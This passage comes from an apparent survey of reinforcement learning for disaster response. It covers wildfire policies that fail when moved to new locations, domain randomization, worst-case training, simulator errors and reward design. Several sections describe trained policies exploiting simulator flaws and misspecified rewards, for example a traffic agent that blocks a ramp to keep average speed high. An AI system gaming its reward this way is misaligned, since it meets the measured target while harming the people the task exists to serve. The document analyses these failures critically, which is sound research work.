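A policy can also be brittle in the place where it was trained. Çetinkaya and colleagues retrained the Pyrenees policy with every fire starting at the same point, in the centre of the usual zone. The new policy scored 0.927 on fires starting at that point, but −0.069 when fires could start anywhere in the zone. If the zone is roughly square, none of those fires started more than about 1.4 kilometres from the training point.

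As with the move to the Pyrenees, the raw drop in score overstates how much performance suffered. The ordinary Pyrenees policy and the two-place policy also did well on the central fire without training on it specifically, so that fire must be easier than most. The harm from training on a single starting point is the gap between the new policy and the ordinary one on varied fires, where the new policy scored −0.069 and the ordinary one 0.017. The new policy still beat the fixed rule and random tactics.

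This result casts doubt on scores from studies that train and test on one fire, including the team's own first attempt. In *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026), first released in December 2025, a policy chose among 24 tactics to direct two large air tankers in Palisades. The fire always started at the same point. The policy began to outscore random tactics after about 1,200 of its 3,000 training fires. Over the last 1,000, its score averaged 0.911, against 0.755 for random tactics. The weather varied from fire to fire, so the policy had not just memorised one sequence of events. But those scores came from the training fires, and the team did not test the policy on fires that started anywhere else.

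Bad weather had a different effect from a new place. Without retraining any policy, the researchers made the air 5 °C hotter, lowered the humidity by ten percentage points and raised the wind by 20 per cent. In Palisades, the three trained policies' scores fell from 0.943–0.973 to 0.326–0.380. The baselines fell further, to 0.148 for the fixed rule and 0.116 for random tactics, so the two-place policy's lead over the better baseline roughly doubled, from 0.113 to 0.232.

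An agency needs both the lead, to judge whether the policy is still worth following, and the score, to judge whether the fleet can cope at all. In this weather, many fires would have escaped even with the best available advice, so the more urgent decision would have been to call for more aircraft or start an evacuation.

The value of a trained policy also depends on how hard the fires are to contain. In mild weather in Palisades, every policy and both baselines scored at least 0.995, so the choice of tactics made almost no difference. In the Pyrenees, where most fires escape even in normal weather, every score fell further below zero in bad weather. The best policies led the better baseline by 0.039 in bad weather, compared with 0.106 in normal weather.

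The Palisades policy handled bad weather in its training location about as well as the other policies, scoring 0.346. But it was brittle when moved to a different location, so its robustness to weather did not guarantee that it would work elsewhere.

### Evacuees who take unfamiliar routes

In *Coordinated Autonomous Drones for Human-Centered Fire Evacuation in Partially Observable Urban Environments* (Mendoza, Kalanther and colleagues, 2025), two drones search a simulated town for one person fleeing a fire. One flies high to see a wide area, while the other flies low and leads the person to safety after reaching them. The person may panic and wander, and buildings block the drones' view. A single policy trained with PPO directs both drones, using a memory of their earlier observations.

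In training, the person followed one of 40 routes between points around the edge of the map, and the fire began in one of four places. Mendoza and colleagues then moved these points at random by up to a set number of cells.

| Change from training | Evacuees reached |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Fire moved by up to 5 cells | 68% |
| Route moved by up to 5 cells | 61% |
| Both moved by up to 5 cells | 66% |
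| Both moved by up to 10 cells | Just over 40% |

The first four figures each have a margin of error of plus or minus four to five percentage points, so the differences among them may be due to chance. The fall to just over 40 per cent is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. At that distance, the person can start anywhere on the map and head anywhere else. For the case where both moved by up to five cells, the paper elsewhere gives 77 per cent instead of 66.

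Mendoza and colleagues describe the policy as still effective at this distance because the average improvement in evacuation time stayed above 70 per cent among the people the drones reached. The improvement is the share of the delay caused by panic that the drones remove. If a panicking person needs 60 steps alone and a calm person needs 30, a rescue that brings the time down to 39 steps removes 21 of the 30 extra steps, or 70 per cent. If everyone the drones missed counts as no improvement, the average over all evacuees is roughly 30 per cent. An average that leaves out the people missed can stay high while the drones reach fewer people, and it could even rise if they reached only the easy cases.

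The study can't show how much of the drop in performance is due to brittleness, because someone who could be anywhere may be harder for any searcher to find, and Mendoza and colleagues compare their drones only with having no drones. A simple search pattern, or a second policy trained on routes across the whole map, would give a better comparison. Mendoza and colleagues also assume that the person calms down and follows the drone as soon as it arrives. As a next step, they propose training on more varied routes and fires.

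### Relief supplies after Hurricane Ian

*CoRe-MARL* (Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. It studies six relief centres that receive perishable supplies at irregular times. Each day, each centre decides how much to hand out locally, keep, and send to each of the other five. A centre has data on its own stock and demand, but for the others it has only the share of demand they met the day before. Each centre has its own policy with a memory, and a shared critic helps train the policies together.

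In training, every disruption followed one of five patterns over 20 days: early recovery, a delayed peak, steady worsening, persistent disruption, or a main shock with an aftershock. Chowdhury and colleagues generated 200 disruptions, trained on 160 and kept 20 for the final test. The test disruptions were new, but they came from the same five patterns in the same proportions. A good test result therefore shows that the policies did not memorise particular disruptions, but it can't show how they would handle a new kind.

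In the second test, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the invented patterns with daily records of power cuts in six Florida counties during Hurricane Ian in 2022, without retraining the policies. None of the counties' records matches a training pattern. Each county also followed its own pattern, whereas in training all six centres experienced the same pattern with different strengths.

| Hurricane Ian test | Share of total demand met | Share met at the worst-served centre |
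|---|---|---|
| No sharing between centres | 72.6% | 27.6% |
| Surplus shared equally | 74.9% | 41.9% |
| Learned policies | 68.6% | 45.4% |

The reward prioritises the worst-served centre, and the learned policies did best on that measure. They led equal sharing by 3.5 percentage points on unfamiliar patterns, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.4 points on familiar ones, so by this measure they show no sign of brittleness.

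The learned policies also met less of the total demand than centres that shared nothing. The same was true on the familiar patterns, so this isn't a failure to adapt. The learned policies shipped supplies equal to about 22 per cent of demand, compared with 13 per cent under equal sharing, and shipments take one to four days and lose some of their contents on the way. Compared with no sharing, they raised the proportion of demand met in Charlotte County, the hardest hit, from 35 to 55 per cent and lowered it in Lee County from 92 to 77 per cent.

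The Ian test is only partly realistic. Chowdhury and colleagues had no records of what people needed, so they assumed that demand rises and supply falls with power cuts, scaled by the number of households that registered for federal aid. They took everyday supply figures from a food bank network's data for other years and reused the training formulas for demand, delays and losses. The test therefore changes only the timing and severity of the disruption. Its 20 runs all simulate the same hurricane with different random noise. Power cuts after a hurricane usually peak near landfall and then decline, which is close to the early-recovery pattern. An earthquake or a second storm might be a harder test.

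### Training on a range of conditions

The most common remedy for brittleness is to vary the simulator during training. In *domain randomization*, the designer chooses which features to vary and sets a range for each, such as wind speeds from 2 to 15 metres per second. At the start of every episode, the program draws a new value from each range, usually with every value equally likely, as *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes. The policy then has to do well on average across all these versions of the simulator.

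This spreads the weights Λ(θ) in the training average J(π) over more kinds of disaster. The two-place policy, trained on two maps, is a very small example. The fixed-ignition experiment instead puts all the weight on one starting point.

Domain randomization assumes that the real world lies within the randomized range, as *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states formally. If it does, a real disaster is just one more variation. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen and Hu (2021) modeled the simulator as a set of possible worlds that differ in unknown quantities, such as friction. They proved that under fairly mild conditions, a policy trained with domain randomization can do well in the real world without any real training data.

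Chen and Hu also found that memory is important. If a policy can't measure how dry the undergrowth is, it can use its memory of how fast the fire spread over the past hour to estimate the dryness and adjust. Without memory, it has to use one compromise for all levels of dryness. The evacuation drones and the relief centres have this kind of memory, but the firefighting network does not, although it does receive the current weather.

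A policy trained on a very wide range of conditions may choose actions that are safe in all of them but work poorly in the most common ones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important quantities as accurately as practical and randomizing only within the remaining uncertainty. It also warns that implausible combinations of conditions can teach a policy the wrong behavior. For instance, a fire simulator that draws wind and humidity independently could run many episodes in weather that never occurs.

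Experiments on tasks simpler than disaster response suggest that designers can't assume training on a wider range of conditions will help, and have to test several ranges. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), Hamed, Naik and colleagues trained three algorithms, including PPO, on 18 simulated control tasks, randomizing the conditions over ranges of five widths. They tested the policies near normal conditions and well away from them. All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, but how much depended on the task, the algorithm, the width of the range and the test conditions.

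### Training for the worst case

Training on an average gives little weight to rare disasters, however wide the range. *Worst-case training* ignores how common each disaster is and looks for the policy whose worst result is as good as possible:

choose π to maximise the minimum of V(π; θ) over all disasters θ

Suppose a region has two kinds of fire. Nine in ten start in the valley and one in ten on a ridge. Training could produce either of two policies:

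| | Valley fires contained | Ridge fires contained | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 20% |
| Policy B | 75% | 50% | 72.5% | 50% |

Training for average performance selects A, while training for the worst case selects B. Out of 100 typical fires, B contains three more than A on the ridge but lets 18 more escape in the valley. Better protection against ridge fires therefore means that 15 more fires escape overall.

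Whether B is the better choice depends on how common ridge fires are and how much damage they do when they escape. B has the better average once ridge fires make up more than 40 per cent of all fires. If an escaped ridge fire does more than six times the damage of an escaped valley fire, B causes less damage even when valley fires outnumber ridge fires nine to one. In that second case, worst-case training is unnecessary, because ordinary training would produce B if the reward counted damage correctly. Worst-case training is most useful when nobody knows how common each kind of disaster will be. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review of robot training, similarly concludes that worst-case training helps when the conditions of use are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance needlessly. The review also describes a compromise called EPOpt,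 which optimises average performance over only the worst part of the range, such as the worst tenth.

Designers often approximate the worst case with an opponent. In *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing*, Nguyen, Kotala and colleagues (2026) simulated a ship-mounted robotic arm that catches a drone in mid-air. A second network controlled the wind and earned reward when the catch failed. With unlimited control of the wind, the opponent would make every catch fail and the drone would learn nothing, so the researchers capped the wind and kept adjusting the turbulence to hold the opponent's success rate near 30 per cent.

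They compared this with ordinary randomized wind, using ten training runs for each. The two methods did about equally well on the moderate seas used in training, with success rates of up to 97.5 per cent. The policies trained against an opponent did better on seas much rougher than any used in training. In the roughest seas, their median success rate was up to 16 per cent higher and they crashed less often. They were also more cautious and ran out of time more often, by less than 3 per cent. In this case, protection against severe conditions had only small drawbacks, though the training and tests all took place in simulation.

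Planning for the worst case doesn't always help. In *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026), a simulated robot pushed an object into position, judging each possible plan by its outcomes in several versions of the simulator. The robot generally performed worst when it judged plans by their worst outcome, and best or nearly best when it judged them by their best outcome. It replanned as it moved instead of using a trained policy, so the result may not apply to deep RL.

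Worst-case training also has a problem when some disasters are hopeless under any policy. In the firefighting study, every policy scored lowest in the Pyrenees, so a worst-case objective over the two training places would depend only on the Pyrenees scores. The two-place policy (0.018) and the Pyrenees policy (0.017) would rank almost equally, although the Pyrenees policy lost more fires in Palisades.

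Regret avoids this problem because it compares a policy with what was achievable in each place. Çetinkaya and colleagues measured it against the best of the five approaches they tested. The two-place policy had no regret in either training place, and the Pyrenees policy had at most 0.030. The largest regret was 0.120 for the fixed two-line rule and 0.132 for the Palisades policy. By this measure, an agency that didn't know where the next fire would be should have preferred the rule to the Palisades policy.

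### What broader training can't cover

Training on a wide range of conditions may not prepare a policy for a disaster that exceeds that range in several ways at once. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies for simulated robots trained with quantities such as friction and mass at up to three times their normal values. In tests at up to four and a half times normal, the policies still did well on most tasks when only one quantity exceeded the trained range, but performance dropped sharply when two did. A wildfire with record heat and record wind on the same afternoon is the same kind of test, and checking each condition separately would not reveal the weakness.

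Training can vary only what the designer thought of and the simulator can represent. More training in new valleys would not have prepared the firefighting policies for a closed airport, because no airport closed in their simulator. Domain randomization also uses the same reward in every version of the simulator, so it can't correct a flawed reward.

Randomizing a simulator's physics during training does not make up for a simulator that is wrong in the same way every time. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a four-legged robot whose designers tried this, but it was not enough to make the policy work on the real machine. They first had to build a more accurate model of the robot's motors, and then randomize only what they were still unsure about.

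## Where simulated disasters differ from real ones

Wildfire simulators also contain errors that repeat in every run, some of which come from simplifications that make the simulators faster. FARSITE, a simulator that fire agencies use, takes about a minute to make a prediction, according to *Assessment of deep learning models integrated with weather and environmental variables* (2025), which tested it on the 2023 Maui fires. At that rate, the 150,000 fires used to train each firefighting policy would take 104 days to run one after another. Researchers who train policies therefore tend to use simpler simulators.

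### A fast fire simulator

Many of these are *cellular automata*, grids in which the next state of each cell depends only on its current state and its neighbours. Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *JaxWildfire*, describe one that they built for reinforcement learning. Its cells have the same three states as those of the ten-by-ten grid, and a burning cell has a certain potential to spread fire to each of its eight neighbours:

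potential = p × (1 + v) × (1 + d) × wind factor × slope factor

Here p is a base rate, v describes how readily the vegetation burns, and d describes how much fuel is on the ground. Both v and d run from −1 to 1, so a cell with no fuel (d = −1) has no potential to spread fire. The slope factor raises the potential uphill and lowers it downhill. The wind factor depends on the wind speed V and the angle θ between the wind and the direction of spread:

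wind factor = exp(aV) × exp(bV(cos θ − 1))

The constants a and b set the strength of the effect. Straight downwind, cos θ is 1, so the second term has no effect. Straight upwind, cos θ is −1, so if bV is 1, the potential is about a seventh of its downwind value.

The simulator adds up the potentials from all burning neighbours to get λ, the expected number of sparks that reach a cell in one time step. It multiplies λ by γ, a measure of how easily the cell catches fire, and calculates the chance of ignition:

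P(ignition) = 1 − exp(−γλ)

If one burning neighbour on the upwind side gives γλ = 0.2, the cell has an 18 per cent chance of igniting in that step. Two such neighbours raise the chance to 33 per cent. A single burning neighbour on the downwind side gives a chance of less than 3 per cent. A random draw then determines whether the cell ignites.

A graphics processor can apply this rule to every cell at once. Çakır and colleagues ran single fires 6 to 35 times faster in JaxWildfire than in PyTorchFire, an earlier simulator that is also a cellular automaton, so this comparison doesn't measure how much faster JaxWildfire is than FARSITE. Under the rule, fire can spread only to cells next to a burning one, so embers can't carry it across a river. Temperature and humidity have no effect.

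Researchers can fit the constants to a real fire. During fitting, the simulator skips the random draws and tracks the probability that each cell is unburnt, burning or burnt out. These probabilities change smoothly with the constants, so the program can calculate how a small change in each constant would affect the mismatch with a map of the real fire. It then adjusts the constants to reduce the mismatch, and repeats. After fitting, JaxWildfire matched California's 2020 Bear fire slightly better than PyTorchFire did. But both simulators had been fitted to that fire, so the match doesn't show that either could predict another one.

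Çakır and colleagues used PPO to train a single air tanker on an invented 20-by-20 grid, and it learned to put the fire out. The starting positions varied, but the wind never changed. Water turned a burning cell into a burnt-out one, which couldn't burn again, whereas a doused patch of real forest can reignite.

### How far predictions miss real fires

Cruz and Alexander (2013), in *Uncertainty associated with model predictions of surface and crown fire rates*, collected 1,278 comparisons of predicted and observed fire speeds from 49 datasets not used to build the models. Only 3 per cent of the predictions came within 2.5 per cent of the observed speed. In about half of the datasets, the average error was between 51 and 75 per cent. The predictions were too slow in 64 per cent of cases, by an average of 49 per cent of the observed speed, and those that were too fast overshot by an average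 of 89 per cent.

Newer figures from California are similar. In *Performance of operational fire spread models in California*, Cardil compared automatic predictions with the first hours of 1,853 fires between 2019 and 2021. The average error was 47 per cent. By vegetation type, it ranged from 26 per cent in shrubs to about 67 per cent in timber, where most predictions were too slow. Cardil concludes that the models are accurate enough to use in real time on new fires, but works for Technosylva, which made the fuel maps. An analyst can correct the inputs by hand as a real fire develops, but nobody does this for the thousands of simulated fires in a training run.

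Some of the error in simulated fires comes from the inputs rather than the fire model. Fox-Hughes, Bridge and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of wildland fire simulators used operationally in Australia*, ran four simulators on ten past fires, using the weather forecasts available at the time. None did well on most of the fires. All four spread the 2013 State Mine fire too fast, probably because the forecast was wrong.

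Fox-Hughes and colleagues chose periods when the fires burned largely unfought, and switched off the simulators' firefighting modules. This is a fair test of fire spread, but a policy's training depends just as much on how the simulator models firefighting by crews and aircraft.

Fitting a simulator to a fire while it burns can improve the predicted shape. In *Neural-Parameterized Cellular Automata for Wildfire Spread*, Zhenirovskyy, Matei and colleagues (2026) extended JaxWildfire's equations with a neural network that sets the constants separately for each cell. They fitted it to the first ten days of six fires in the western United States and predicted the next ten. They measured overlap as the area burnt in both the prediction and reality, divided by the area burnt in either or both. Averaged over all 20 days, including the fitted ones, the overlap ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. If the predicted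 and real areas are the same size, an overlap of 0.6 means that the prediction misses a quarter of the real burnt area.

The lowest score came from the Ferguson fire of 2018, where a second fire started away from the first. The simulator can only spread fire from cells that are already burning, so it missed the second fire until the two merged. Fuel maps also cause errors. In these six fires, 11 to 65 per cent of the burnt area lay where the maps showed no tree canopy, and earlier simulators of this type treated such land as unable to burn.

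### When the fire arrives early

Errors in speed do the most harm when a plan depends on timing. Suppose crews can clear a firebreak along any of three lines ahead of a fire, and need four hours to reach a line and clear it. The simulated fire moves at 0.5 kilometres an hour. The last column shows when a real fire would arrive if the simulated speed were 49 per cent below the real one, the average for the predictions in Cruz and Alexander that were too slow.

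| Distance from fire to line | Simulated arrival | Real arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 km | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 3 km | 6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 5 km | 10 hours | 5.1 hours |

A policy trained in this simulator will send the crews to the line at three kilometres. In the simulation, they finish it two hours before the fire arrives, so choosing the line at five kilometres would give up another two kilometres of forest without any benefit. The real fire reaches the nearer line after 3.1 hours, while the crews are still working there. They would have finished the farther line in time. Even an error of 35 per cent, which Cruz and Alexander suggest as a reasonable standard for such models, would bring the fire to the nearer line six minutes before the crews finish.

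An experienced commander might leave a safety margin in case a fire spreads quickly. Training an agent in a simulator where fires never spread quickly tends to remove such margins, because they only reduce the agent's reward. Varying the fire's speed during training could restore some of the margin.

### How a policy comes to depend on simulator errors

A policy's score in a simulator is its real value plus an error. Training keeps whatever scores highest, so it favours policies whose scores are too high as well as policies that are good. Suppose 100 plans, far fewer than a training run tries, are equally good, and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The errors will average about zero, but the highest score will typically be about 25 points too high.

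Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "Simulation Optimization Bias" and warn that the resulting behaviour could damage a robot. Their method estimates the size of the bias and stops training based on that estimate.

The best-documented examples come from robotics. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot by predicting its next position and speed from recent ones. Singh rebuilt this simulator using 200 seconds of recorded walking, then trained walking policies in three rebuilt versions and in the original. Policies from the rebuilt versions earned simulated returns between 3.79 and 5.13, compared with 2.07 for the policy from the original. But when Singh tested them in a separate physics simulator, the policies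 from the rebuilt versions fell in every episode, while the policy from the original fell in 10 per cent.

The robot never falls in the recording, so the rebuilt simulators had no examples of what makes it fall. At most 0.2 per cent of their episodes ended in a fall. The policies had moved into postures and speeds far from any in the recording, where the simulators' predictions were wrong in the policies' favour. Singh ran no tests on a real robot, so the case shows a policy exploiting one simulator's errors and failing in another.

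Better predictions did not reliably fix the problem. Singh made 18 adjusted copies of the original simulator, and all of them predicted the robot's motion over the next few steps more accurately than the original, but 13 produced policies that failed. Singh measured accuracy on the movements of a competent robot, but a policy in training tries many other movements. The same could happen with a fire simulator that closely matches past fires, because those fires include only the tactics that real crews used.

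A simulator's equations can cause the same problem. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to make a soft robotic fish swim. Their water model calculates thrust from the tail's speed at each instant, so a tiny, rapid flutter propels the simulated fish just as well as a long, slow stroke. A policy with direct control of the motor learned to flutter the tail. Capping the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy made the strokes even smaller and more frequent. The researchers expected the flutter to fail in real water but didn't test it there. They solved the problem by limiting the tail's beat frequency to the range in which they had checked the water model against the real fish.

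The wildfire simulator FARSITE can't spread fire across urban land, so it could not simulate the town of Lahaina burning on Maui. *Assessment of deep learning models integrated with weather and environmental variables* explains that FARSITE's prediction for one stage of the Lahaina fire looked better than those of the other models only because of this limitation. A policy trained in a simulator with the same flaw would not be penalized for leaving a town undefended.

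### Late reports and late departures

Simulators often give the policy better information than a commander would have. Çetinkaya and colleagues, for example, assume perfect information, whereas reports of a real fire can be late or wrong. If the fire in the firebreak example is moving at almost one kilometre an hour, a map that is 30 minutes old puts the front almost half a kilometre from its true position. A broken radio link can also delay or block orders, so a crew may receive an instruction that is an hour out of date, or none at all.

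These problems can be simulated. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) introduces FLARE, in which eight firefighting units each receive a detailed map of only the area around them and a coarse summary of the whole fire, but not their teammates' locations. The simulator also blocks aerial firefighting at random times and rejects orders that break its rules. However, the maps are up to date, so FLARE covers missing information better than late information.

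Residents' behavior is harder to model than radios. Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* that existing evacuation models are too optimistic because they treat people as rational and alike. Studies of real evacuations describe people who delay, pack belongings, look for pets, help relatives or distrust the alarm.

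Suppose 1,000 cars have to leave a town on a road that carries 500 an hour, and a fire will cut the road after three hours. If drivers leave evenly over the first two hours, everyone gets out with an hour to spare. If 600 of them wait two hours until they can see smoke, only 500 of those get out in the last hour, and the fire traps the other 100. Training a policy on the first pattern gives it no incentive to send buses or traffic officers early.

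Mendoza and colleagues use a language model to play each resident, with the aim of making behaviour more varied. They give it a description of the person, including their age, family, trust in alerts and tolerance of risk, and it outputs whether that person leaves and by which street. The researchers drew partly on a virtual-reality experiment that recorded which routes people chose. In one check, a cautious resident walked home along the edge of the map, far from the fire, while a risk-taker passed closer to it. This shows that the descriptions affect the model's output, but it is weak evidence about how real people behave. A designer could still use such a simulator to test whether a policy works when residents leave late.

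### Why crews can seem to make fires grow

A simulator's designers could use records of past fires to learn what crews achieve, but agencies send more crews to worse fires. The severity of a fire affects both the number of crews and the outcome, a problem called *confounding*.

Suppose each crew reduces a fire's daily growth by 20 acres. A mild fire that would grow by 240 acres a day gets two crews and grows by 200. A severe fire that would grow by 1,100 acres a day gets ten crews and grows by 900. Because the fire with eight more crews grew by 700 more acres, a model fitted only to crew numbers and growth would wrongly predict that each extra crew adds about 88 acres. A policy trained in a simulator with this error would learn to keep crews away from fires.

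Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression*, tried to correct for this using 8,336 daily records of American fires from 2015 to 2024. Their method, *double machine learning*, has three steps:

1. One model predicts the next day's growth from the weather, terrain, vegetation and current state of the fire, without using the number of crews.
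2. A second model uses the same information to predict how many crews the fire would normally get.
3. A third model tests whether fires that got more crews than predicted also grew less than predicted.

A simple regression on the same data found that fires with more crews grew more. After the correction, growth fell as crews increased, and each extra crew made less difference than the one before. However, the researchers constrained the third model so that it could not show growth rising with extra crews, whatever the data. They also left out zero effects when averaging four models, to avoid a flat curve. The correction is therefore better evidence that confounding is a problem than of how much an extra crew reduces growth.

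The method also can't correct for anything missing from the records, such as a commander's view of an approaching wind shift. The model's predictions explained only about 29 per cent of the variation in fire growth in the test years. Boussioux and colleagues left out days when a fire grew by more than 4,000 acres, so the model does not cover the most extreme days.

They then used the fire model to assign crews across many fires at once, using mathematical optimization rather than deep RL. Optimization searches directly for the best schedule and can calculate how far a given schedule might be from it. The table shows the estimated savings over 12 weeks of each summer when crews stay within their own region, compared with sending no crews.

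| Way of assigning crews | Acres saved, 2023 | Acres saved, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 42,569 | 52,709 |
| Largest fires first | 51,894 | 55,011 |
| Nearest fires first | 64,572 | 87,486 |
| Greatest next-day benefit first | 71,620 | 98,515 |
| Optimization | 148,185 | 183,924 |

Optimization saved almost twice as much as the best simple rule, though this was only 4.3 per cent of the burnt area in 2023 and 2.1 per cent in 2024. The same fire model guided the optimization and scored the results, so some of the lead may come from the model's errors. The first three rules don't use the fire model, so they can't benefit in this way.

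Past firefighting can also distort a simulator that has no crews in it. Zhenirovskyy and colleagues fitted their simulator to fires that crews were fighting, so its constants already include some of the crews' effect. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest using the simulator for reinforcement learning in future. If simulated crews are then added, the simulator counts part of the effect of firefighting twice, and a policy trained in it may learn that a small crew is enough.

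### Tests outside the simulator

A field trial could show how much these errors matter in practice, but the studies of firefighting, storm surges, truck charging and relief supplies did not include one.

The robotic fish offers a distant comparison. To complete a stage of training, its policy had to reach more than 95 per cent of its simulated targets. In an outdoor pool, with no further adjustment, the fish came within five centimetres of 11 out of 22 stationary targets. The two sets of targets were not matched, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much performance fell outside the simulator. Maloney and colleagues later found that their model of the motor had also been badly wrong, so the fish swam fairly well despite large errors in the simulator.

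The researchers could also put the fish back and try again. A fire service can't fight the same wildfire twice, so if a policy's plan contains a fire, nobody can observe what the usual plan would have done. Agencies would need to compare results from many fires, and if they used the policy mainly on the easier ones, the difficulty of the fires would confound the comparison.

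## How a reward function can ask for the wrong thing

An agency comparing results from many fires must first decide whether to count lives, homes, forest, money or some mixture. The designers of a policy must make the same decision before training starts, because the reward has to be a single number that the simulator can calculate at every step. This number is the *proxy reward*. It only approximates the *true reward*, which is what the designers or the public want, because nobody has a formula for everything people care about in a disaster.

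*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the proxy reward, which the policy is trained on, and the true reward, which measures what the agency wants. It often does little harm, because putting a fire out early improves almost any measure an agency could choose. *Reward hacking* is the harmful case, in which a policy scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one.

### Wrong weights, wrong measure, wrong scope

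*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts mismatches between the proxy reward and the intended one into three kinds. In one kind, wrong weights, the proxy includes the right losses in the wrong proportions, for example by counting a burnt house as no worse than ten burnt hectares of scrub.

A proxy can also use the wrong measure for the right goal. In one simulation by Pan and colleagues, a policy controls a few automated cars among human drivers where a ramp joins a highway. The goal was to keep journeys short, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped their car on the ramp permanently, which kept the average speed high because the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. During an evacuation, the same reward could trap the residents of a side valley at the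 junction while traffic on the main road flows freely.

A proxy has the wrong scope when it covers only part of the area, time or people that matter. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into local streets. Evacuation planning has a similar problem when the reward counts only some of the people who need to leave.

### Who gets a seat on the bus

Lischka and Kulcsár reward their network for the number of people that buses bring to the shelter, and assume that everyone else drives. This count is a sensible measure for their aim of reducing congestion. An agency that wants to evacuate everyone also needs to consider who has no car, and the reward does not include this.

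Suppose a bus has time for one more round and earns one point for each person it collects. It can pick up 40 people near the shelter, who all own cars, or 12 residents of a care home across town, who have none. Training favours the first choice because it earns more points. But if the 40 car owners would drive out anyway, sending the bus to the care home gets 52 people to safety instead of 40. The same reward puts outlying districts at a disadvantage, because the bus could fill up twice in the centre in the time a long drive takes.

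The training data could add to the problem. Lischka and Kulcsár use about 25,000 taxi trips in San Francisco as a rough guide to where people are. They place pick-up points at road junctions, choosing a junction more often if it is close to where a trip started or ended, and draw the number of evacuees at each point at random, from one to five. A district where few people take taxis will therefore appear less often in both the training and test cases, so test results could be near-optimal even if that district is served poorly.

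This reward would be easy to change. Each pick-up point has a "prize", which counts towards the reward, and a separate figure for the seats its people need. Lischka and Kulcsár set the two equal but note that they could differ, for example to favour children. A planner could set the prize to the number of people without a car, which would be 12 for the care home and zero for the car owners. Finding out who has no car would probably be harder than changing the reward.

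Lischka and Kulcsár also cite an earlier system for rerouting public transport in an evacuation, whose reward penalises inequity. A reward that favours equity can leave more demand unmet overall. In the Hurricane Ian test, relief centres whose reward favoured the worst-served centre met less of the total demand than centres that shared nothing.

### What a hectare is worth in the firefighting study

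The reward that Çetinkaya and colleagues use is more complete, because it covers four kinds of loss. It comes from a score:

score = 1 − ¼ × (area/max area + cost/max cost + emissions/max emissions + deaths/max deaths) − escape

The last term is 1 if the fire leaves the map and 0 otherwise. Each maximum is the most the region could lose, which for deaths is the whole population. The policy's reward at each step is the change in the score.

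| Maximum loss | Palisades | Pyrenees |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt area | 9,087 hectares | 9,938 hectares |
| Cost | €191 billion | €17.5 billion |
| Emissions | 131,224 tonnes of CO₂ | 2,364,064 tonnes of CO₂ |
| Deaths | 300,000 | 10,000 |

Dividing by the maxima puts hectares, euros, tonnes and deaths on a common scale, and keeps the score between −1 and 1 in every region. But it also fixes how much of one loss is worth how much of another. In Palisades, a burnt hectare lowers the score by 0.25/9,087 and a death lowers it by 0.25/300,000, so the hectare counts as much as 33 deaths. The study does not give these ratios, but they follow from its published maxima by simple division:

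| Loss | Equivalent deaths, Palisades | Equivalent deaths, Pyrenees |
|---|---|---|
| One burnt hectare | 33 | 1 |
| One tonne of CO₂ | 2.3 | 0.004 |
| €1 million of damage | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The figure of 33 is the average number of people per hectare of burnable land, and probably nobody chose it. Each death counts for less in a region with more people, so a death in Palisades lowers the score one-thirtieth as much as a death in the Pyrenees. The two-place policy was trained on both rewards together, with no correction for this difference.

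The real Palisades fire killed 12 people, according to Çetinkaya and colleagues. In the reward formula, 12 deaths lower the score by 0.00001, about as much as burning a third of a hectare. The death of every resident would lower it by 0.25, a quarter of the penalty for letting the fire leave the map.

Çetinkaya and colleagues call the measure "notional" and report no harm from it. In most fires, the four losses probably rise and fall together, and a policy that contains the fire early reduces all of them. The danger is greatest when the aircraft can't protect everything. In the simulator, burning towns cause most of the deaths and cost, while burning vegetation causes most of the emissions. The policy faces a choice between the two, because its available tactics include protecting urban areas and protecting highly combustible vegetation.

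The study ranks its policies by the combined score and by the share of fires contained. A policy could do well on both while sacrificing lives to save forest. Counting deaths separately for each policy would reveal this and take little extra work, since the simulator already records deaths at the end of every fire. Çetinkaya and colleagues themselves urge users to audit such systems for outcomes like abandoning the people the systems are supposed to protect.

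Discounting creates a second mismatch, between the score and the return that training maximises. Undiscounted changes in the score would add up to the total change over the whole fire, but a discount factor of 0.99 per step makes a loss at step 144 count about 24% as much as the same loss at step 1.

In an extreme example, one plan loses 0.3 points in the first step and then contains the fire, for a final score of 0.7. Another loses nothing until step 144, when the fire leaves the map and the score drops to 0. Their discounted returns are −0.30 and −0.24, so training favours the plan that lets the fire escape. Delaying an escape is valuable if people use the time to leave, but the discount is the same whether or not they do.

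The formula also doesn't count damage outside the map. The episode ends when the fire leaves the map, so the penalty is one point whether the fire moves on to bare rock or to the next town.

### Restrictions before the hospitals filled

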